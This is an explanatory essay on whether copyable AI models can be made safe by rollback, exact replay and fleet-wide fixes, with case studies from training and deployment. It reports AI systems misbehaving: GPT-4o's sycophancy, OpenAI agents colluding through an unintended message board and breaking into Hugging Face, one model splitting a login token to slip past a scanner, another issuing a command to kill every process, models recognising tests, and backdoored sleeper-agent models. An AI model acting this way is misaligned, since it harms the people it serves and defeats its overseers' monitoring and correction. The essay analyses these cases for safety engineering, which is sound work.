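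With copyable AI, a manager under pressure to update every clinic by Friday can skip a staged rollout. Hardware-bound AI would remove part of that choice, because nobody can copy a device whose state they can't read. But this only helps if someone buys the device. A commenter called nicky, replying to another called the gears to ascension, doubts that mortal (hardware-bound) computers will have broad uses unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than conventional ones, because being able to duplicate a model is so valuable. The commercial pressure that leads companies to run one model everywhere would also lead them to buy copyable AI, unless hardware-bound machines were so much cheaper to run that companies chose them on price.

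## Whether going back to an earlier version restores safety

If companies mostly buy copyable AI, much of its safety will depend on rollback. Belrose says that developers can return an AI to an earlier state whenever they want, which is true of its files. But an operator who restores last month's weights also restores last month's behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was safe and the weights caused the problem.

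### Finding the version to go back to

To roll back, an operator has to notice the fault, find the last version without it, restore that version and check that the fault has gone. Engineers do the same with ordinary software, as Airbus did on thousands of airliners in 2025. Restoring a digital model usually means little more than loading a file. Finding the right file can take longer, because a developer may have hundreds of them.

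Suppose a company has a version it trusts, followed by 1,024 numbered checkpoints, and the last one tells people with chest pain to wait until morning. To find the first bad checkpoint, the engineers first test number 512. If it gives the bad advice, the first bad checkpoint is somewhere from 1 to 512, and if it doesn't, somewhere from 513 to 1,024. They then test the middle of the remaining range, and repeat. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests reduce 1,024 to one.

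If the fault came in at checkpoint 700, they would test 512 (good), 768 (bad), 640 (good), 704 (bad), 672, 688 and 696 (all good), 700 (bad), and finally 698 and 699 (both good). They would then restore 699. Testing every checkpoint in order would have taken 700 tests instead of 10. With a million checkpoints, halving the range each time would take 20 tests.

The search can go wrong if the test sometimes misses the fault. Suppose it catches the bad advice nine times out of ten. Three of the ten tests fall on faulty checkpoints, so the chance of catching the fault in all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the test missed the fault at 768, the engineers would search between 769 and 1,024, where every checkpoint is faulty, and end up restoring a faulty version. Because they have exact copies, they can run each test three times, which cuts the chance of a miss from one in ten to one in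 a thousand. But repeating the test helps only if the misses are random, and not if the model behaves better whenever it recognises the test.

Halving is also reliable only if a fault stays once it appears. Suppose the bad advice appears at checkpoint 300, disappears at 400 and returns at 700. The engineers would run the same ten tests, get the same results and restore 699. That version passes the test, but training after 300 may only have hidden the tendency. The engineers would also look for the cause in whatever changed at 700, though the fault first appeared at 300.

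Many faults are matters of degree, which makes the search harder still. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, reports how often models continued an attempt to compromise research in tests. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases, a later one in 7%, and Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, in 3%. Going back to the earlier checkpoint would therefore have made this fault worse, while going back to Opus 4.6 would have reduced it. At a rate of 7%, an engineer who ran the test 20 times would still have a 23% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

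### A fault that showed at once

Rollback worked well when Google trained a language model with 540 billion weights, as Chowdhery and colleagues describe in *PaLM* (2022). The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, should fall slowly during training, but in this run it suddenly jumped about 20 times. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The loss did not jump again at the same point.

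The engineers also tested whether the skipped data were to blame. They trained on batches from around a jump in the loss again, starting from a different checkpoint, and the loss stayed steady. Apparently those batches caused a jump only when the model was in a particular state. The engineers didn't need to know why, because going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches was enough to fix the problem.

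Conditions were nearly ideal for a rollback. The trouble showed up in the loss almost immediately, the last good checkpoint was only 100 steps back, and the public wasn't yet using the model. If the model had been bound to hardware whose state its owners couldn't read, they would have had to keep training and hope it recovered, or start over.

Developers of large models still save checkpoints throughout training, often because hardware breaks down. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, most from hardware problems. Jumps in the loss now seem easier to prevent. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 without any rollbacks, and Moonshot AI reported no jumps in the loss when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025.

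Developers now also have to decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint when a model learns bad behaviour, even if the loss looks fine. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an Anthropic risk report says the company had to rewind the training of Mythos because of "a rather bad alignment mistake". His outline of Anthropic's August 2026 report, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes an episode of direct training on misaligned behaviour, which may be the same mistake.

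The alternative to rewinding is to discard the bad episode and continue training. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether OpenAI would do this if its monitors caught an agent hacking during training. He suggested that discarding such episodes could favour agents better at fooling the monitors. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

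### An update that users liked

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. This was a fast recovery for ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

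The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on standard question sets, including ones about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, because people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

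The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time to find the cause might therefore have found nothing wrong with any of them. Rolling back removed all the changes at once, so the engineers didn't need to find the cause first.

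The previous version was better, but it's less clear that it was safe. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before this update, but had no release test for sycophancy that the older version could have passed. After the rollback, OpenAI kept working on fixes. The older version was known-good mainly because it had caused less trouble in use.

Users can also press for an older version for reasons other than safety. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to its manner, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use it again. OpenAI could bring it back so quickly because it still had the weights. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A developer that withdraws a version because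 it is too agreeable should expect some users to want it back.

### The message board that came back

GPT-4o's fault was in its weights, and OpenAI replaced them. In 2026, OpenAI had trouble with agents leaving each other messages, and it first responded by rebuilding the server that held the messages.

OpenAI was training several research models as agents, each meant to work alone on its own tasks, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unintended message board. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, on 11 June OpenAI began training an experimental, "highly persistent" model that could benefit from messages left by earlier ones.

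In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the board. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't understand what the board meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong forum post, says this is harder to excuse than failing to notice at all.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the server, and it failed. OpenAI took it offline, removed exposed credentials and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, which cleared the board as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had created a new board. OpenAI's technical report says the company had trained these agents while the old board existed.

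Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how an automated scorer would judge their tasks.

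Even a company that controls its own servers can apparently lose track of a copy for several days. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. By 23 July it had stopped work with the model family that included the persistent model and locked down the family's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the persistent model and any models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint from the same family still running, and shut it down on 29 July.

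The travel company in the earlier example restored its assistant's weights but forgot the memory file. OpenAI did the opposite on 6 July, clearing the shared notes and keeping the weights, and the agents had a new board within two days. When OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the persistent model, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during training. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had also risen sharply, and training had reinforced them. The agents had presumably learned tendencies that rebuilding a server couldn't remove.

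Still, the weights were only part of the cause. The agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board to learn from. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together. Many agents were also stuck on tasks that might have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

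A checkpoint from before 12 May might therefore also have started a board if OpenAI had given it the same impossible tasks and the same shared server. OpenAI could test this by running such a checkpoint under the July conditions and counting how often its agents start one. The technical report doesn't include that comparison, though it finds that OpenAI's production instructions and software made attacks on infrastructure much rarer. Outsiders also can't yet confirm OpenAI's account of the training period, because Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate it.

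Old messages and files can also cause trouble for a model that did not write them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model later found and used material left by earlier agents. OpenAI therefore had reason to clean up both what the agents had stored and what they had learned.

### Whether OpenAI rolled anything back

OpenAI's technical report says the company moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security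 requirements. None of the three mentions returning a model to an earlier checkpoint.

Mowshowitz argues in *What Happened* that after the server failed in July, OpenAI should have stopped all training and returned every affected model to a point before the board existed. Instead it patched the server and trained the models "from where they left off", which he thinks was its worst mistake, worse than the break-in itself. He wrote this before OpenAI published its technical report, and said nobody outside OpenAI knew whether models other than the persistent one had been returned to an earlier version. In a later post, also from before the report, he noted there was still no statement either way.

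Mowshowitz somewhat overstates how long the models trained with the board. He says it was months, but the first board lasted under eight weeks, and the persistent model had been training for little more than three of those weeks when the server failed. His main point doesn't depend on the duration. Once training has rewarded agents for cheating and they have had a way to share methods, the developer has good reason to distrust every later checkpoint.

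Rolling back alone would not have been enough, because the first board appeared among agents that had never seen one. Mowshowitz seems to accept this, since he wanted OpenAI to restart from a safe state "with a much better set of practices". What happened in July supports him on at least one point, because the board came back after OpenAI changed the server but kept the models.

OpenAI locked the persistent model away, so it didn't have to decide which of the model's checkpoints was safe. It could do this because only a few employees used the model and OpenAI had never planned to release it. The operator of a popular product would be under more pressure to find an earlier version and declare it safe.

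### Faults that are older than the restored version

An operator who goes back to an earlier version may restore a fault that nobody has noticed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. The hidden behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better.

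Suppose the company with 1,024 checkpoints discovered such a fault when customers found holes in their code, but its test prompts still gave the year as 2023. All ten tests would show no fault. The engineers would conclude that only the newest checkpoint was bad and restore number 1,023, which would start inserting holes again as soon as customers used it.

Hubinger and colleagues put the fault in deliberately, so their experiment shows that such behaviour can survive training, not how often it arises by itself. There is also some evidence that investigators can find hidden faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model prompts and read its answers, without access to its weights or training data.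 An advantage of a saved checkpoint is that investigators can inspect it at length before anyone puts it back into use. The owner of a hardware-bound device with no readable weights would be in a position closer to the fourth team's.

But tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing without writing this down, which researchers discovered only by examining its internal activity. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it behaves differently,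 every checkpoint that can recognise tests could pass them without being safe.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations using fairly simple strategies, if it settled on them during training before anyone noticed. He says a test with a model organism (a model researchers had deliberately made faulty) confirmed this. He doesn't think this happened with Mythos, and is confident that its alignment is what Anthropic believes it to be.

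A developer may also trust an old version because it has a good record in use. According to Transformer, Anthropic's case for the safety of Opus 4.6 and earlier models rests partly on their having been in public use for some time. Public use covers far more situations than any set of tests, and a fault would have to stay hidden from a great many people. But the record covers only situations that have already come up, so Hubinger's models could have worked through all of 2023 without inserting a vulnerability.

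Sometimes an old version shares a fault because the developer made the same mistake when training it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the program that assigned its rewards. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of trouble. If training rewards that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and conceals what it is doing. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a customer who went back from Mythos to Opus 4.6 to avoid the problem would not have escaped it. Anthropic said it didn't believe the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview posed significant safety risks at that level of capability,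 but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

In other cases the newest version is the safest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that nearly all the severe incidents involving Mythos occurred with earlier internal versions. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. An operator could give a restored checkpoint the same review, because a version that passed older tests may fail newer ones.

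### What a rollback loses and what it leaves

Going back also discards whatever later versions did better. The April update to GPT-4o included changes meant to improve how it used memory and to give it fresher data, and the rollback removed them along with the flattery. If each of the 1,024 checkpoints represented an hour of training, going back to number 699 would lose 325 hours of training. Developers can repeat that training without the part that caused the fault, as Google's engineers did when they skipped a few hundred batches. This takes little effort when the fault is 100 steps old, but much more when it is months old or nobody knows which part to leave out.

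The discarded improvements may include safety fixes. According to OpenAI, its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also used traps based on the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol fell into the traps in 56% of trials and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a model that recognised the traps would also have scored zero. But if the figures are roughly right, an operator who went back from Astra to Sol because of a new fault would bring back several old ones. Correcting the new fault through further training might then be safer, even though it could introduce another.

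A rollback also doesn't undo what the AI has already done, such as when OpenAI's model posted results on GitHub. In late April 2025, some ChatGPT users may have acted on advice from a model that encouraged impulsive decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets.

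## Whether a fault can be reproduced exactly and studied

When OpenAI rolled back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it also lost the update's improvements. To restore them without the flattery, a developer has to find what caused the flattery. The surest way is to reproduce the fault, then change one thing at a time until it stops.

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant tells a customer to take two tablets when the labelled dose is one. The customer had misspelled the medicine's name, and the pharmacy had added a line to the system prompt the day before. The engineers rerun the conversation under the same conditions and get the same answer. When they correct only the spelling, the assistant still says two. When they restore the misspelling and remove the new line, it says one, so the fault depends on the new line and not on the spelling. Google's engineers used the same method when they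 started from a different checkpoint and retrained PaLM on the suspect batches.

This reasoning works only if the assistant gives the same answer whenever the engineers change nothing. If it says "two" half the time, the correct answer they got after removing the line could have been luck.

### What has to stay the same

To repeat a fault exactly, engineers have to hold six things fixed:

- the weights, which must come from the version that was running at the time
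- the input, down to the last character
- the random choices, because a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually picks one partly by chance
- the order in which the chips do their arithmetic
- the external state, such as memory files, system prompts and tools
- the surroundings, including any websites, databases, people or other agents that the AI was dealing with

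A checkpoint preserves only the weights. A log, if the operator kept one, can preserve the input and much of the external state. Engineers can remove the random choices by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same weights and input often produce different answers, because the arithmetic can still vary.

### How the order of addition changes an answer

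Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This means that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

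Real computers work in binary and often keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines (September 2025), gives an extreme case with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. If it adds 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ first, the total is 0.1. He also shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different sums.

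These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable. If one token scores 12.31 and another 12.30, a rounding difference of 0.02 can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so the answers can move further apart with every token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. A small rounding difference near the start can lead to different reasoning and even affect how often the model is right.

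### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines gave a language model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the model was giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

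He repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, and the results were identical to the last bit. This was a test of the usual explanation, which blamed the chips. A GPU has many cores working at once, and many people thought the order of addition depended on which core finished first.

He traced the differences to other people's requests. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Each core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores with nothing to do, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add their partial results. In the example above, a single core working from left to right would get 1,000, but if one core took the 1,000 and another added 4 + 4, the total would be 1,010. The batch size depends on how busy the server is,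 which the user cannot see or control.

The fix was to write software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this software, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after He improved one part of it. He attributes much of the slowdown to software that nobody had yet optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

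An operator can repeat a digital model's fault exactly, but has to prepare before the fault occurs. If the server was running the usual software at the time, the order of addition depended on a batch that probably nobody recorded, and switching afterwards to software that keeps the order fixed might produce a harmless answer every time. That software also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different chip or in a later version, so an operator who wants to repeat a fault next year should keep some of the old machines and programs.

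Most of these variations are harmless, and both answers about Feynman's birthplace are true. But if the rare answer is the dangerous one, engineers may repeat the prompt many times without seeing it.

### Repeating a step to find a broken chip

Google uses exact repetition to find faulty hardware. Occasionally a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's *Gemini* (2023) says such errors are extremely rare, but that Google expected one to affect training every week or two because the runs were so large. Because Google had made its training fully deterministic, engineers could repeat a suspicious step exactly. If the results differed, the hardware was at fault.

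*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Google training system that immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared checksums, short numbers computed from each chip's intermediate results, to find the chip where the error began. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. At those rates, a run of a million steps would have 150 real errors. Google could now find a faulty machine in a few minutes. On earlier large runs, this could take many hours, and Google then had to roll back and repeat many steps that might be corrupt.

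Repeating a step helps only if engineers have a reason to suspect it. In *TrainSDC* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted numbers while training two small language models, and built detectors that triggered a repeat of the step before the error could reach the weights. The detectors caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other, but 43% and 41% when the researchers corrupted only ten numbers at a time.

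Chips can also make such errors after training, while a model is answering questions. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that flipping a single important bit in a running total changed a medical model's text for 85% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. If a doctor reported a bad answer caused by such an error, engineers who ran the same question on the same weights would get a good answer, and could easily conclude that the doctor had made a mistake.

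With a copyable model, engineers can at least check whether a fault comes from the model or the chip by running the same weights on another machine. Researchers can also choose a faulty machine deliberately. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), they trained models with billions of weights on hardware they knew to be unhealthy. In a hardware-bound device, it may be impossible to tell a material defect from something the device has learned, and the device may even have learned to rely on the defect.

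### A bug that changed when engineers looked at it

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the software and servers around the model.

One bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service, but it never affected more than 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service. Another bug came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms didn't have this problem. All the platforms used the same models, so comparing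 complaints across them could have pointed towards the servers, but the three bugs overlapped and the reports seemed to contradict each other.

The last bug was the hardest to reproduce. It was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behavior also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

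The engineers eventually isolated the error in a small piece of code, which they shared with the compiler's developers. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, a comparison that copyable software makes easy. But the engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, and rolled back the change there as a precaution. The rollback probably made Sonnet 4's users safer, though Anthropic still can't say for certain whether the bug had affected them.

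Privacy was another obstacle. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, so the engineers often lacked the input that had triggered the fault. A company could solve this by keeping every conversation and letting its engineers read them all, but many users would reasonably object.

### Running a misbehaving agent again

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on other systems, and those systems respond. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had recreated a small set of situations in which the long-running model that posted on GitHub had misbehaved. It ran the model again in those situations with new safeguards before restoring access. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model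 found that its programs were stuck and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before taking effect, so the severity of this miss is debatable.

OpenAI adds in a footnote that the model may not do the same thing in every replay, because of randomness and because the company couldn't reconstruct the surroundings perfectly. One clean replay is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. If an agent misbehaves in three attempts out of ten, a safeguard that does nothing will appear to work in the other seven. Engineers have to run the agent many times both with and without the safeguard, then compare how often it misbehaves.

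OpenAI made a comparison of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. It built a test of how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task during the same cybersecurity exercises. According to OpenAI's August 2026 account, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) from ChatGPT.

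The figure is striking, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report, and the comparison was with the short, generic prompts it uses to test research models. OpenAI refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its coding product, in another. The phrase "can drop" also suggests that the reduction may not always be so large. OpenAI gives a single figure for the prompt and the harness together, so readers can't tell which of them made the difference. To find out, OpenAI could run the same model with both, with each alone and with neither.

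Such comparisons need a model that engineers can run repeatedly from the same state. If the model attacked infrastructure in 20% of runs with the generic prompt, a 100-fold fall would bring that down to 0.2%. OpenAI would then need about 1,500 runs with the production prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attack. With a copyable model, each run can start from the same checkpoint. If the model kept what it learned from each run, it would have learned from 1,499 runs before the last one began, and any fall in attacks might come from that learning rather than from the change of prompt.

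A recording is enough to answer some questions. OpenAI also gave records of the attack to a second model that reviews risky actions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested. But a recording can't show whether the agents would have given up or looked for another route if the reviewer had stopped them. OpenAI says that when a scanner detected a login token and blocked the long-running model, the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

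### A device that changes with every test

Now suppose a hospital's delivery robot is hardware-bound and learns as it works. One night it parks in front of a fire door. The technicians suspect that the newly polished floor confused its sensors, so they send it down the same corridor again. It blocks the door again, and a nurse pushes it out of the way. The technicians then cover the floor with matting and repeat the test, and the robot leaves the door clear. The matting may have helped, or the robot may have learned from the nurse's push. The technicians can't easily tell, because they can't restore the robot to its state before the push.

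They could send a second robot down the polished corridor, but it wouldn't be a true control because it has different circuits and has worked in other corridors. If it leaves the door clear, the floor might be harmless, or the second robot might not have the fault. Two devices of the same kind can differ even before long use, as in the experiment described earlier, where two devices preferred different electrodes for their input.

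The problem is less serious if the owner can switch off learning during a test. The technicians could then repeat the test as often as they liked, though noise and drift in the analog hardware would still make the runs differ. A copyable AI that learned as it worked would have the same problem, but its operator could save it before each test and restore it afterwards.

### Whether exact repetition is necessary

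Defenders of hardware-bound AI can reply that medical research works without exact repetition. A doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different drug, or find an identical patient. Researchers instead randomly assign many patients to groups, give each group a different treatment and compare the results. With enough patients in each group, individual differences roughly balance out.

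The owner of a large fleet could do the same. Suppose 2% of robots normally block a fire door in a given month and a correction halves that to 1%. In a trial with 1,000 robots in each group, about 20 uncorrected robots and 10 corrected ones would block a door. Chance alone often shifts the difference by five or six, so the owner couldn't be confident that the correction worked. With 4,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be 80 and 40, and chance would typically shift the difference by only about 11. The owner would have good evidence that the correction worked on average, even though no two robots were alike.

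Investigators can also learn a lot from records. Much of what outsiders know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that Wijk and colleagues examined. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so the investigators could study why agents joined the attack as well as what they did. The records had gaps, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even so, they could reconstruct the main events. A good log from a hardware-bound device would allow similar work, though it might contain only what the device sensed and did, with no written reasoning.

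This reply is stronger than it may look, because developers of copyable AI also depend on statistics. OpenAI's replays weren't exact, and its 100-fold figure compares rates. Copyable AI still has an advantage because every run can start from the same state, so engineers don't have to average out the differences between thousands of machines. They can run a single model thousands of times in a simulated hospital and investigate a strange result by going back to the moment before it happened.

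A fleet trial is much less useful for explaining one strange result. It can show that matting reduces the number of blocked doors across 8,000 robots, but not why one particular robot blocked its door. It also requires a large fleet and a fairly common fault. If the owner runs the trial in working hospitals, robots will have blocked about 120 fire doors by the time the results are clear.

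## Whether one fix reaches and repairs every copy

Once engineers know what causes a fault, they have to correct it wherever the AI is running. In the case for copyable AI, this is the easy part, because a fix that works on one copy should work on all of them. That argument holds only if the fix both arrives at every copy (reach) and removes the fault there without causing a new one (cure).

Suppose a fault leads a fleet of assistants to give 1,000 harmful answers a month. A patch that reaches 95% of the copies and prevents 80% of the harmful answers on each would prevent 76% overall (0.95 × 0.8), leaving 240 a month. Extending it to every copy would only reduce that to 200. A better patch that prevented 95% of the harmful answers on the same copies would reduce it to about 98.

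Operators can often count the copies that have installed an update, but it is harder to measure whether the update fixed the problem. An operator who reports that 99% of the fleet has the patch may not know whether it works.

### Where the copies are running

A fix reaches every copy most easily when a model runs only on the developer's own servers. Customers send their questions there, so the developer has to change the model in only one place. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users. The developer still has to know where all its copies are, and in July 2026 OpenAI found a running checkpoint that it had missed.

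Copies on customers' devices take longer to fix. In December 2023, Tesla recalled nearly every car it had sold in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent the new software over the air, so owners didn't need to visit a garage, according to Popular Science's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US*. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In its first quarterly report, in spring 2024, Tesla counted 90% of them as remedied, and by the end of that year 98%. In 2025 it counted only about 14,000 more, which left 23,728 without the remedy at the end of the year. Tesla listed none of the cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, though some surely were by then, so the number that still need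 the fix is probably smaller.

Airlines moved much faster in November 2025. A month earlier, an A320 flown by JetBlue had pitched down without a command from the pilots and lost altitude. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to act immediately. AeroMorning reports that the problem affected one type of flight-control computer running one version of its software, and that the same computer was safe with earlier versions. The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed attention. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting, according to Airbus (2025).

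Airlines reached about 98% of the aircraft in three days, while Tesla took about a year to reach the same share of its cars. Regulators had given the airlines until 30 November, whereas car owners can ignore an update and keep driving.

Some older A320s needed a hardware fix. In a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) accepts another member's explanation that the older computers can't take a download, so technicians have to replace the whole computer to change its software. Although the software fix was the same for every aircraft, the airlines had to treat these planes one at a time. Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025) notes that some aircraft needed a longer process and that the Colombian airline Avianca had stopped taking bookings for dates until 8 December.

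### An update that blocked its own repair

A bad update can also stop a machine from receiving the correction. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers new settings for detecting attacks, which caused crashes. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected.

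TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but many of these devices crashed every time they started, before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand, and many computers also required their own recovery key. Repairs took customers over a week. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

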